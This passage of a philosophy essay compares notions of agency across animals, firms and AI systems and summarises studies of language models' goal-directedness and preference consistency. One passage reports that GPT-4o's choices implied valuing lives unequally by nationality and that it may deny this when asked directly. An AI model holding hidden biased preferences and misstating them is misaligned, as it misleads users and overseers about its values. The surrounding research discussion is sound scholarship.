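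Sceptics can point out that the rat needs to do very little with its information to pass the devaluation test. A person who learns that a lever brings pellets could use this to feed a friend, or to infer from an empty tray that the dispenser is broken, but the test detects only one use. Someone who thinks, like Davidson, that a belief needs a large network of other beliefs will say that the rat has an internal link with a useful effect, and that "pressing brings food" is our description of the link rather than something the rat believes. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) use the more cautious terms "belief-like" and "desire-like" in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*.

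The philosopher Susan Hurley defends a position between these two in *Making sense of animals*. She argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where they have reasons that apply only in particular contexts. She accepts that an animal's reasons must be connected with one another and allow for mistakes, but denies that the animal has to be able to use them in every kind of inference. On this view, a rat can have a reason to press a lever without being able to apply what it knows anywhere else.

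Hurley's view fits the experiments best. The sceptic is right that a rat's belief about the lever would be much poorer than ours, but poor beliefs could still guide behaviour in the way the causal theory requires. We may also be able to say more precisely what these beliefs contain. Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, argues that we can compare the distinctions dogs and people can make, then describe a dog's belief about a squirrel in human words and exclude the associations that only people have.

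None of this shows that rats have intentions in Bratman's sense of a commitment to a plan. Orangutans and bonobos that keep a tool for later use, or ravens that do something similar, might provide better evidence. But *What can associative learning do for planning?* reproduced the main patterns in two such studies with a model that learns by association and does not plan. This doesn't prove that the animals produced those patterns in the same way. Heyes (2012), in *Simple minds*, warns against ignoring associative explanations, but also against assuming that they are better than more cognitive ones.

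O'Brien is willing to count creatures that cannot plan as intentional agents. She imagines a hungry cat that stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog, takes fright and retreats until the dog has gone. She compares it with a child who stops reaching for an apple because she realises that it belongs to her friend and thinks it would be wrong to take it. Only the child treats something *as* a reason, or recognises that she has more than one option. O'Brien suggests using these abilities to distinguish kinds of intentional agent, so the cat could still count as one.

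### The wasp and the cricket

Allen and Bekoff wanted psychologists to take more account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson thought this was risky because evolution can make unthinking behaviour look sensible in the conditions where it evolved, so we have to see what the animal does when conditions change.

Philosophers' favourite example of such a test involves the digger wasp *Sphex*. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she goes inside for what looks like a sensible inspection. She then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In 1879 the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that when he moved the cricket a short distance while the wasp was inside, she dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect the burrow again. He did this forty times, with the same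 result each time.

Dean Wooldridge retold the story in 1963, and Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made it famous as an example of mindless rigidity, for which Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish". The philosopher Fred Keijzer went back to the original observations in 2013 and found that the results had been mixed from the start. Fabre himself had found another group of wasps that dragged the cricket straight in after he had moved it two or three times. Studies continued until 1985, but none established that these wasps normally repeat the routine endlessly. Keijzer concluded that the story is misleading about insects.

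Even if a wasp did go back into her burrow forty times, we could conclude less from it than people have assumed. Going back takes her little effort, and a cricket that has moved might be a sign that something is wrong. Fabre moved the cricket, but he didn't change what dragging it achieved or whether the cricket was worth having, so his experiment tests neither of Heyes and Dickinson's criteria.

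More recent experiments suggest that insects can be quite flexible. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues let bumblebees watch another bee earn sugar water by moving a ball to a target. The demonstrator always moved the farthest of three balls, because the experimenters had fixed the other two in place. When the observers had their turn and all the balls could move, they usually chose the nearest one, even if it was a different colour. They had evidently learned more than a sequence of movements. But the experimenters didn't test whether the bees would stop moving the ball if the sugar water became less attractive.

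Makoto Mizunami and colleagues came closer to the devaluation test in 2019, when they taught crickets to associate a smell with water. After brief training, crickets that had drunk their fill no longer responded to the smell, but after long training they still did, much like the overtrained rats. But water followed the smell whatever the cricket did, so the experiment didn't test whether crickets have beliefs about the effects of their own actions. The evidence therefore supports flexibility in insects, and perhaps something like a changing desire, but the belief criterion remains largely untested.

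### Can a firm decide what all its members reject?

The members of firms, courts and committees have beliefs and desires, but that doesn't mean the groups themselves do. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups do. List and Pettit count something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both.

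Their argument starts from a problem with voting, which Pettit illustrates with an example. Three people own the firm they work for and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that protects them from electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is justified if and only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
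|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three rejects one condition, so they all oppose the sacrifice. Yet each condition has majority support. If the firm adopts the majority view on every question, it accepts all the reasons for giving up the pay rise but still refuses to give it up. Condorcet's voters produced a circular ranking, whereas this group makes contradictory judgments about what is true and what follows from it.

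In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are connected in this way, no voting rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any consistent set of views from each member, gives every member equal weight, and lets the same pattern of votes produce the same result on every question.

To stay consistent, the firm could vote only on the three conditions and accept whatever follows. It would then forgo the pay rise, although Ann, Ben and Carla all think it shouldn't. So we couldn't work out the firm's view on the pay rise just from its members' views on it. List and Pettit conclude that a group that keeps its judgments consistent can have attitudes of its own. These attitudes still depend on what the members think about the whole set of questions and on how the group combines their answers.

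A natural objection is that Ann, Ben and Carla's attitudes still explain everything. None of them wants to lose the pay rise, but the money goes on the device because each intends to follow the voting procedure. The philosopher Robert Rupert has similarly argued that attributing mental states to a group adds nothing once we know what its members think and how their documents and other tools affect them.

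List and Pettit can reply that we often understand a firm better at the group level. If Ben retires and Dana replaces him, the firm may still treat the danger as serious, and we can predict that it will buy the same device for a second workshop. Like Dennett's Martians, someone who tracked only the individuals would miss this pattern. The firm's "belief" is therefore useful for prediction, but a realist wants to know what in the firm functions as a belief. The best candidate is probably a policy that the staff have recorded and act on. The policy can be mistaken, the staff can revise it, and it affects what the firm does, though only through people who understand it.

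Heyes and Dickinson's tests apply to firms too. If the board learns that a new tax has made a product unprofitable, it can stop production before selling another item at a loss. Many crowds couldn't do this, because they have no procedure for acting on what they learn. Much like an overtrained rat, a factory may also keep making the product out of routine long after the board has decided it isn't worth making.

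## Which of the four notions do AI systems satisfy?

A firm acts only through people, but a computer program can run for hours without anyone directing it. This makes the program's behaviour harder to explain by pointing to the people around it. Programs also vary widely, so we will use three examples.

A *maze program* learns to play a simple video game by reinforcement learning. It tries moves, scores a point whenever its character reaches the exit, and gradually makes the moves that led to points more often. A *chatbot* answers a single question, such as which of two restaurants would suit a birthday dinner. It runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. A *booking system* uses the same language model, but also has a web browser, an email account and a file for notes. It works for an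 hour on a request to organise the dinner for twelve people.

### Doing something and responding

All three are minimal agents by Dretske's criterion. When the maze program moves its character left, the nearest cause is a computation inside the program. The chatbot replies only because someone typed a question, but the question triggers the reply through the chatbot's internal states, much as a light may trigger a rat's lever press. If the user then edits the reply, the words on the screen change without the chatbot doing anything.

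It is less obvious which entity the internal states belong to, since one computer may run many conversations at once. List (2024) considers a similar question about free will in *Can AI systems have free will?* He says that free will would belong to the whole system that the computer and software implement, not to the physical device, just as we attribute free will to a person and not to her brain.

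All three also satisfy the bare AI notion. The chatbot senses a string of text and responds with another. The stronger version, which requires a goal, separates them more clearly. If its training has gone well, the maze program reaches the exit from many starting points and recovers when something knocks its character off course. But if its training has ended and someone reverses the game's controls, it will fail in the same way as the thermostat whose heater we replaced with a cooler. The booking system can find that one restaurant is full and try another. The chatbot never learns what happened at the dinner. Its only feedback comes from its own reply, because each word it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next.

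### How steadily do language models pursue a goal?

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model that anyone can download, mazes drawn in text and asked it for one move at a time. In 7-by-7 mazes, 97 per cent of its moves were the best available, compared with 79 per cent in 15-by-15 mazes. Rotating the maze, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a habit such as moving right.

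When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of trials, and three quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from texts about games to associate keys with progress.

The researchers also trained a second network to work out, from the model's internal activity, what was in each square of the maze. It labelled about 70 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the goal near its true position. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one. This suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal map rather than the lack of a goal. But it is unclear whether the decoded map guides the moves.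 Overall, the moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one, and altering the activity in a single layer, at the places from which the researchers had decoded the map, didn't change what the model did.

The model could see the whole maze before every move, so it had nothing to remember. The booking system, however, has to keep track of which restaurants it has tried.

A system may also do badly because it lacks ability and not because it lacks a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Their measure is

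GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result it would get if it made full use of its abilities.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each reading was typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. To estimate R*, the researchers asked the model to find the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers it would build if it made errors of the same size. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, so a model that could average 17 cm by measuring as well as it can, but averages 16.5 cm, scores 1.5/2, or 0.75.

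Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model thirty times per task with three, four and five blocks. Most models scored below 1 on the tower task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored so close to 1 that the researchers couldn't be sure they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights to build a tower than when it only had to find the height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead with a poor arrangement without doing so.

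The models did better at carrying out plans. In another task, they had to build two towers of similar height while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted them. The two best models still used nearly all their ability. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level it was capable of.

A model that scores below 1 may still have a goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that its training may also have rewarded short answers, so that it balances accuracy against brevity, as an animal balances food against effort. The models they tested are also well behind those in use in 2026, so the scores may be a poor guide to current systems.

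Their measure differs from that of MacDermott and colleagues, which is based on how well a goal predicts behaviour. A clumsy system that does its best will score high on the first measure and lower on the second. Two people who disagree about how goal-directed such a system is may therefore agree on all the facts but be using different notions of goal-directedness.

### Do their choices fit a utility function?

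Whether the maze program satisfies the rational-choice notion depends on its design. If, like the first of the two fruit machines, it stores a number for each option and takes the available move with the highest number, its choices from any one square satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. But while it is learning, it will probably make some random moves to find out what they do, and these will look like violations of the axiom.

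Researchers usually ask language models for their preferences directly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, to choose between outcomes in many pairs, such as saving certain numbers of lives in different countries. They fitted a utility function to some of each model's choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94 per cent of the time on average, and at least 88 per cent of the time for every model and type of outcome.

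In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 AI models about 500 outcomes, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining the right to own property. Their statistical analysis treats the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average, so that an AI model nearly always picks the outcome with the higher average if the two averages are far apart, but is often inconsistent if they are close. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would produce circular preferences, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires.

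Some of these preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly.

A model's choice may also depend on how the question is asked. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, cite earlier findings that models' judgments change with the order of the options and the wording of the question. To account for order, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. A model that always picked the first option would then choose the parrot exactly half the time and appear indifferent, but someone who asked it only once would get a definite answer determined entirely by the order. As with the worms in the feeding experiment, the averages may be more consistent than the individual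 choices.

Chawla and colleagues therefore tested whether models remain inconsistent when the wording and order stay fixed. They asked seven openly available models to compare items within four sets of 50: jokes, people in the path of a runaway car, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of atoms. They tested for *strong stochastic transitivity*, a condition that a model must meet if it has one ranking and makes random errors of the kind that methods like Mazeika and colleagues' usually assume. For example, if such a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time.

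All seven models broke this condition more often than chance could explain. GPT-OSS-20B even made circular choices. It would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

A model can break the condition even if every ranking it uses is coherent. If it picks A over C only 60 per cent of the time in the example above, a single ranking with random errors can't explain its choices. Switching between transitive rankings could, because 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.9, which is below the limit of 1 that Regenwetter and colleagues derived for people who switch in this way. Chawla and colleagues offer the same explanation for language models, which learn from millions of writers with incompatible values. Switching between rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. In the runaway-car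 dilemmas, the effective number of rankings, which gives less weight to those that seldom apply, ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for human respondents. For jokes, however, Gemma 4 31B's number was 3.1. Some models also seemed to need several rankings for city populations, and it is hard to see how a conflict of values could explain that.

These results are compatible with those of Zhou and Ackerman. The two teams asked different models about different things, and a single ranking may predict 94 per cent of choices even if the rest follow a pattern it can't explain. Data can show whether one ranking or several fit a model best, but we have to decide how much inconsistency a rational-choice agent may show, and we already allow some in people and pigeons.

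We also have to decide which entity we are testing. The chatbot recommends only one restaurant, and one choice isn't enough to test for consistency. The evidence concerns the underlying model across thousands of separate conversations, none of which affects the others. The booking system makes many related choices in an hour and can consult its notes about earlier ones, so it could be more or less consistent than the model it runs on.

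### From preferring to wanting

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether the preferences they had measured moved the models to act, as desires would. They asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the model's piece won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. Each model wrote one version for an outcome in the top third of its ranking and another for one in the bottom third. Three other language models, which didn't know the outcomes, judged which version was better.

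Across 8,400 such pairs, the version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The models could have written better, since when the prompt ended with an appeal to make an effort, the result won 77 per cent of the time against a version written without the appeal.

This resembles the devaluation test, in which rats that had learned to dislike a food worked less for it. The models' work did not vary with how much they had seemed to value its result. However, a conscientious translator who prefers one charity to another might do equally good work whichever received her fee. The models did write worse when success would fund something generally harmful. Those versions won only 40 per cent of the time against versions with no sponsor, so the work's consequences could make some difference.

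Mazeika and colleagues had found a closer link between preference and behaviour. When they asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. But naming a painting only states a preference. For now, there is much better evidence that language models rank outcomes than that they are motivated to bring them about. The ranking is enough for a behaviourist economist, but not for a philosopher who wants to ascribe desires.

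### Do any of them act for reasons?

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* reports Butlin's argument that model-based reinforcement-learning programs, like the simple program that could pass the devaluation test, act for reasons. According to Butlin, they represent facts that count in favour of their moves, given their goals, and act on those facts. Even a model-free maze program is somewhat sensitive to means and ends, since it learns to make moves that earn nothing immediately but lead to a reward later.

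Dung accepts this account of how the programs work but doesn't think that working this way is enough for intentional action. Parts of a person's brain may calculate the results of possible movements without her being able to notice or think about it, and we wouldn't want to call every such calculation her reason. He proposes that a system acts intentionally if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether a system could qualify in some simpler way.

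Butlin grants that philosophers often have something more demanding in mind, so this dispute is mainly about what intentional agency requires. If it requires reflection, neither the model-based program nor a rat qualifies. If it requires only that representations of goals and means work together to produce behaviour, Butlin's case is fairly strong. The dispute is also partly factual, since it depends on whether a given program can combine its information freely and revise it in light of evidence. Dung thinks it conceivable that some current or near-future programs can.

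More broadly, he proposes describing agency along five dimensions instead of looking for a single yes or no. A system may be high on one dimension and low on another. The table applies these dimensions to our examples. We derive the verdicts on the booking system from his definitions, because he mainly discusses language models without such tools.

| Dimension | Maze program | Chatbot | Booking system |
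|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Yes, and more so if model-based | Minimal | Yes |
| Autonomy: acting without prompting, and learning | Yes, it plays on by itself | No, it waits for a question | Some, it continues after one request |
| Efficacy: affecting the world without help | Low, its world is virtual | None, a person must act on the answer | Higher, it can make the booking |
| Planning | Minimal | Unclear | Some, if its plans hold together |
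| Intentionality: acting for reasons | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

On this view, we needn't decide whether the maze program is more of an agent than the booking system. The profile also shows how much a language model gains from a browser and an email account, even if the model itself hasn't changed. But the dimensions don't replace all of Okasha's notions, because consistency of choice is not one of them. They also don't settle the dispute with Butlin, which becomes a dispute about what should count towards the last dimension.

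List is more willing to count AI systems as intentional agents. Like Dennett, he asks whether we can explain a system well by treating it as an intentional agent. Unlike Dennett, he allows that a good explanation of this kind may be only evidence of intentional agency, rather than what makes the system an agent. Suppose the booking system writes to a second restaurant. We can explain this by saying that it believes the first one is full and has the goal of finding a table for twelve. A description of the calculations in its processors would also be accurate, but it would leave out the pattern, as the Martians' description of the stockbroker did in Dennett's example. List argues that the lower-level description no more rules out the higher-level one than a description of someone's neurons rules out her reasons for voting.

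One objection is that a language model may give two users opposite answers, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. List replies with Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that a program may predict text about the world better if some of its internal states track how the world is. Training could therefore produce something like beliefs unintentionally. List also cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models have internal representations of places and dates that are robust to changes in the prompt's wording.

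This dispute is largely about facts, and experiments can help resolve it. But the reply works better for beliefs than for desires. An internal map of cities doesn't motivate a system to seek out any of them, and Zhou and Ackerman's later results give some reason to doubt that a model's stated preferences have much influence on what it does.

The devaluation test could in principle help with the booking system. Suppose the system is looking up opening hours and finds an email telling a guest that the birthday dinner is off. If it stops searching without being told to, it has apparently combined the purpose of its search with the news that this purpose no longer matters. But the rats had never worked for a food they already found disgusting, whereas a language model has probably learned from many texts in which people cancel a booking after a change of plan. To rule out imitation, experimenters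 would need a case unlike anything in the training text, and it is hard to be sure of finding one.

Whether the system has intentions in Bratman's sense is a further question. It might write in its notes that the dinner will be on Friday, then stop considering other days and look only for restaurants that are open on Fridays. The note would then function much like a commitment. But if the system reconsidered the day each time it read the note, or if changing one word of the request made it forget Friday altogether, the note would be only text that it sometimes uses.

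### Whose goals are they?

Some philosophers and biologists deny that AI systems are agents even in a basic sense. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) start from three conditions given by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders: a basic agent must interact with its surroundings, act without constant direction from outside, and change its behaviour through experience. A bacterium qualifies because it continually adjusts what it does to survive. Formosa et al. argue that current AI systems only pursue objectives that people have set for them, and that a language model such as ChatGPT doesn't learn from its encounters as they happen. They think such systems are even further from full autonomy, because the systems can't critically examine the values that training has given them. In that respect,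 the systems resemble people whose values are the product of severe oppression.

This argument makes a factual claim about learning that is plausible for the chatbot, but the maze program changes with experience throughout its training. The booking system can record that a restaurant never answers emails and act on this later, although the language model inside it stays the same. List notes that Floridi and Sanders themselves thought artificial systems could be agents.

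A bacterium, like the maze program, didn't choose its goals and can't revise them. If the bacterium satisfies a notion of agency and the program doesn't, something about living things must make their goals their own.

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, argue that only cells, and organisms made of them, are agents. On their account, an organism makes the materials it consists of and acts to keep itself alive, so it can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from its own existence. A machine does not produce its own hardware, and it is unclear whether the machine or its maker should judge whether it has succeeded. They conclude that any agency a machine seems to have reflects the agency of the people who built it.

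They rely partly on Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, which requires individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the same definition and reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that an AI system's hardware or software distinguishes it from its surroundings, that it uses computing resources to affect them, and that it follows a norm because its makers programmed it to reduce errors or collect rewards.

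Both sides agree that somebody else installed the program's goals. They disagree about whether a norm installed that way can be the system's own, and no experiment on the maze program would settle that. Soto and Sonnenschein seem closer to what Barandiaran and colleagues meant, since the latter's definition requires norms that the system generates itself. But the origin of a goal can't be the whole explanation. Breeders and a shepherd may have given a sheepdog its interest in herding, yet the dog still does the herding. Unlike the maze program, the dog has a life to maintain, and we have to decide whether the notion of an agent should require that. Whether anyone could make a machine that maintains and rebuilds itself is a factual question, and Soto and Sonnenschein are pessimistic about it.

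Longin denies that any current system is an intentional agent in Davidson's sense, arguing that its representations come from its developers and do not emerge from the system itself. His argument seems right for a program whose engineers wrote "if the floor is dirty, vacuum" into it, but is less convincing for systems that learn. The developers of GPT-OSS-20B chose its training, but as far as anyone knows they did not put in the blurred map of the maze that Arghal and colleagues decoded.

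## Do the four notions form a single scale?

A booking system seems more of an agent than a thermostat, and a person seems more of an agent than either. If Okasha's four notions formed a scale like this, anything that satisfied a higher notion would also satisfy every lower one. School arithmetic works roughly this way, because a child who can do long division can almost always subtract. Psychologists who design tests call this kind of scale a Guttman scale, and a perfect one has no exceptions.

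Okasha places the minimal notion at the bottom and the intentional one at the top, with the AI and economic notions between them. We can test this ordering by checking, for each pair of notions, whether anything that satisfies one must satisfy the other.

### Is every agent a minimal agent?

Something that changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings must be behaving, so every intelligent agent is a minimal agent. A weathervane isn't an exception, even though it turns to match the wind. The wind pushes it round, so by Dretske's criterion the turning happens to it, and it has no sensor that could set off a movement of its own. Intentional agents are minimal agents too, because the beliefs and desires that cause their behaviour are inside them.

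Whether every rational-choice agent is also a minimal agent depends on what counts as choosing. A trickle of water that always takes the steepest open channel behaves consistently, but gravity moves it. If choosing requires an inner process that selects among alternatives, the water doesn't choose, and anything that does is a minimal agent.

An agent in a weaker sense need not be an agent in a stronger one. A wind-up clock is a minimal agent because a spring inside it drives its hands, but it does not sense, choose or believe anything.

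### Adjusting and choosing

An intelligent agent needn't be a rational-choice agent. Nematodes go to one smell rather than another, but they preferred one smell to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Rational choice rules out such circular preferences. A thermostat is a weaker counterexample because it adjusts to the temperature but never has alternatives to choose between, so an economist might say we can't test whether it chooses rationally.

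In the other direction, the machine that takes fruit from a tray by following a stored ranking chooses consistently but fails the stronger AI notion, which requires pursuing a goal despite disturbances. It meets the bare AI definition because it has to detect which fruits are there. If a sheet of glass covers the apple, the machine still detects the apple and ranks it first, so its choices remain consistent. But it can't get round the glass, and pushes its arm against it until someone switches it off.

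The economic notion is therefore more demanding than the bare AI notion, but neither it nor the stronger AI notion guarantees the other.

### Intentional but inconsistent

Suppose one of Tversky's students chooses the gamble with the bigger prize in nine of the ten possible pairs, but in the tenth chooses the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one because it has a better chance of winning. She can give a sensible reason for each choice, so all ten are intentional. But her choices contain a cycle, so no utility function fits them.

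Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discussing Okasha's book, notes that people often appear to violate the norms of rational choice theory, and that this has long led critics to question whether the theory describes human reasoning at all. Consistent choice doesn't guarantee beliefs or desires either, since the fruit machine chooses consistently without believing or wanting anything.

One reply is that an agent must be roughly consistent to have beliefs and desires. Davidson and Dennett both held views of this kind. Suppose a man says he wants to catch a train, walks towards the station, turns back at the corner, sets off again, and carries on like this all morning without being able to say why. At some point we would stop saying that he wants to catch the train. If behaviour makes no sense at all, we can't explain it by beliefs and desires.

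This seems right, but it doesn't make the four notions a single scale. We can easily say that the student wants money and a decent chance of winning it, even though one of her ten choices doesn't fit the pattern, while the economist's test requires all ten to fit. The economist also compares choices made on different occasions from different menus, whereas to make sense of what someone is doing, we mainly need her action to fit what she believes and wants at the time. Someone whose tastes change with her mood may therefore make sense every time and still have no single utility function.

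If we relaxed the test to allow one lapse in ten, most people would pass, and intentional agents would usually be rational-choice agents as well. But this would be a generalisation about people that depends on how many lapses we allow, not a consequence of what the two notions mean.

Even when a person counts as an agent under both the rational-choice and intentional notions, the two may describe her behavior differently. Suppose someone resolves every evening to go to bed at eleven but watches videos until two in the morning. Her choices are consistent, so an economist can say that she prefers the videos. The philosopher Barnaby Crook objects in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that if preferences are whatever choices reveal, everything people do without coercion satisfies their preferences by definition. We then can't say that she is acting against the goals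 she set herself on reflection. The intentional notion lets us say this because it distinguishes what she intends from what she ends up doing.

All of this assumes the behaviourist reading of the economic notion. On Hausman's mentalist reading, a rational-choice agent would need much of an intentional agent's psychology, plus a consistency that many intentional agents lack. The economic notion might then belong at the top of the scale instead of in the middle.

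### Intentional but inflexible

An intelligent agent needn't be an intentional one. The thermostat is one example, and animals can provide others. Babcock and McShea explain a beetle's steady course by the polarised light that directs it, and they hold that this kind of goal-directedness doesn't require intentionality.

It is harder to say whether every intentional agent is an intelligent agent, because people sometimes act intentionally but rigidly. For example, a woman with a compulsion washes her hands for the tenth time in an hour. She wants to get rid of germs, believes that washing removes them, and washes for that reason. But she doesn't stop when she sees or is told that her hands are clean.

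This is a counterexample if we are classifying actions, since the tenth wash is intentional but doesn't respond to the information that ought to end it. It isn't one if we are classifying agents, because she adjusts normally to most other things. Even her compulsive behaviour is flexible about means, since she goes to another tap if the first runs dry. O'Brien deals with compulsion in the same way.

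It is hard to imagine an intentional agent that lacked this capacity altogether. A belief about one's surroundings must be able to change when those surroundings do, and a desire must be able to produce different behaviour when combined with different beliefs. Something whose states could do neither would be much like O'Brien's imaginary bee, which keeps flying at a barrier.

The minimal, AI and intentional notions therefore form a scale, at least when we apply them to agents rather than to single actions. The economic notion does not fit on this scale. Any agent that meets it also meets the minimal notion and the bare AI notion, but not every such agent is intentional, and some intentional agents do not meet the economic notion.

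### Two ways to order the notions

Okasha's ordering is more plausible if it ranks the notions by how much psychology they require of an agent, because only the intentional notion requires an agent to represent its goals and how to reach them.

Something with enough psychology for the intentional notion may still fail a test that demands less psychology, such as the rational-choice notion's test of consistency. Consistency is a pattern in behaviour and needs no mental abilities. Having a mind doesn't always help to produce it and can even make it harder, as the choices of Tversky's students suggest.

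We could also order the notions by how many kinds of entity satisfy them. Okasha says that virtually all organisms are intelligent agents, that rational-choice agency is fairly widespread in biology, and that most organisms are certainly not intentional agents. This again puts the intentional notion at the top, as the most exclusive. But a smaller group needn't lie inside a larger one. For example, some violinists can't drive, even though there are fewer violinists than drivers.

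### Ten entities

This table uses Dretske's criterion for the minimal notion and the bare definition for the AI notion. It uses the behaviourist reading of the economic notion, with the modest test of what counts as a choice. It takes the intentional notion to require that an agent represent goals and means, but not that it reflect on its reasons. Entries that are a plain "yes" or "no" are fairly settled on these assumptions.

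| Entity | Minimal | Intelligent | Rational-choice | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | No | No | No | No |
| Heart | Yes | Disputed: does it sense anything? | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Disputed: does it choose? | No |
| Plant | Yes | Yes | Disputed: does it choose? | No |
| Nematode | Yes | Yes | Disputed: tests conflict | Disputed: little evidence for it |
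| Rat | Yes | Yes | Disputed: consistent in some tests | Disputed: passes devaluation tests |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Disputed: often inconsistent | Yes |
| Firm | Yes | Yes | Disputed: depends on how it decides | Disputed: its members may explain everything |
| AI agent | Yes | Yes | Disputed: depends on the system and the test | Disputed: do its preferences move it to act? |

The heart is a borderline case because it beats faster when adrenaline reaches it. It is an intelligent agent if the rest of the body counts as its surroundings and responding to adrenaline counts as sensing.

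Without the economic column, no row has a "yes" to the right of a "no", as we would expect if the remaining notions formed a scale. Seven of the ten entries in the economic column are disputed, for different reasons. For bacteria and plants, we have to decide what counts as a choice. We know that rats and people choose, but we have to decide how much inconsistency to allow.

Some of the settled entries would change under stricter definitions. For example, Formosa and colleagues' argument against AI agency doesn't affect the "yes" for the bare AI notion, but it would affect the entry for the stronger one.

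### Tomasello's sequence

The psychologist Michael Tomasello intends his sequence of goal-directed, intentional, rational and socially normative agents to form a single scale. Each type adds a level of control to the one before.

Lizards are his living example of goal-directed agents. According to emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency*, a blog post about his book, he contrasts them with nematodes, which move along and eat whatever food enters their mouths. A lizard has to leave its hiding place, go where there are insects and pick out a particular one. Mammals, his intentional agents, can also try out possible actions in their minds before acting, which may be what a rat is doing when it stops at a fork and looks back and forth.

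On his account, great apes are rational agents because they can also monitor their own decision-making and understand causes. In one experiment, chimpanzees apparently inferred that a hidden banana was in the cup at the lower end of a tilted beam. Humans became socially normative agents when they began to form joint goals and to hold one another to shared standards.

A chimpanzee that is "rational" in this sense might still make circular choices among three fruits, picking the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. The fruit machine never does this, but it can't monitor its decisions or investigate what caused the beam to tilt.

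Tomasello's ladder also starts much higher than Okasha's. Spinuzzi (2023), in a blog review, quotes Tomasello as saying that agency marks "the dividing line between biological and psychological approaches to behavior". Okasha's minimal and AI notions both include entities on the biological side of that line. Tomasello places nematodes below the first level of agency, even though they adjust to their surroundings and passed an economic test of their food choices.

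Tomasello's scheme makes it easier to see how a creature might get from one type to the next. In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), he distinguishes the types by how the creature regulates itself, and also applies such types to children's development. In *Agency and Cognitive Development* (2024), he proposes that infants are goal-directed agents from birth, representing only how things actually are, and that their abilities change as their decision-making machinery matures. We can use Okasha's notions to judge whether an infant qualifies as an intentional agent, but they don't explain how it became one.

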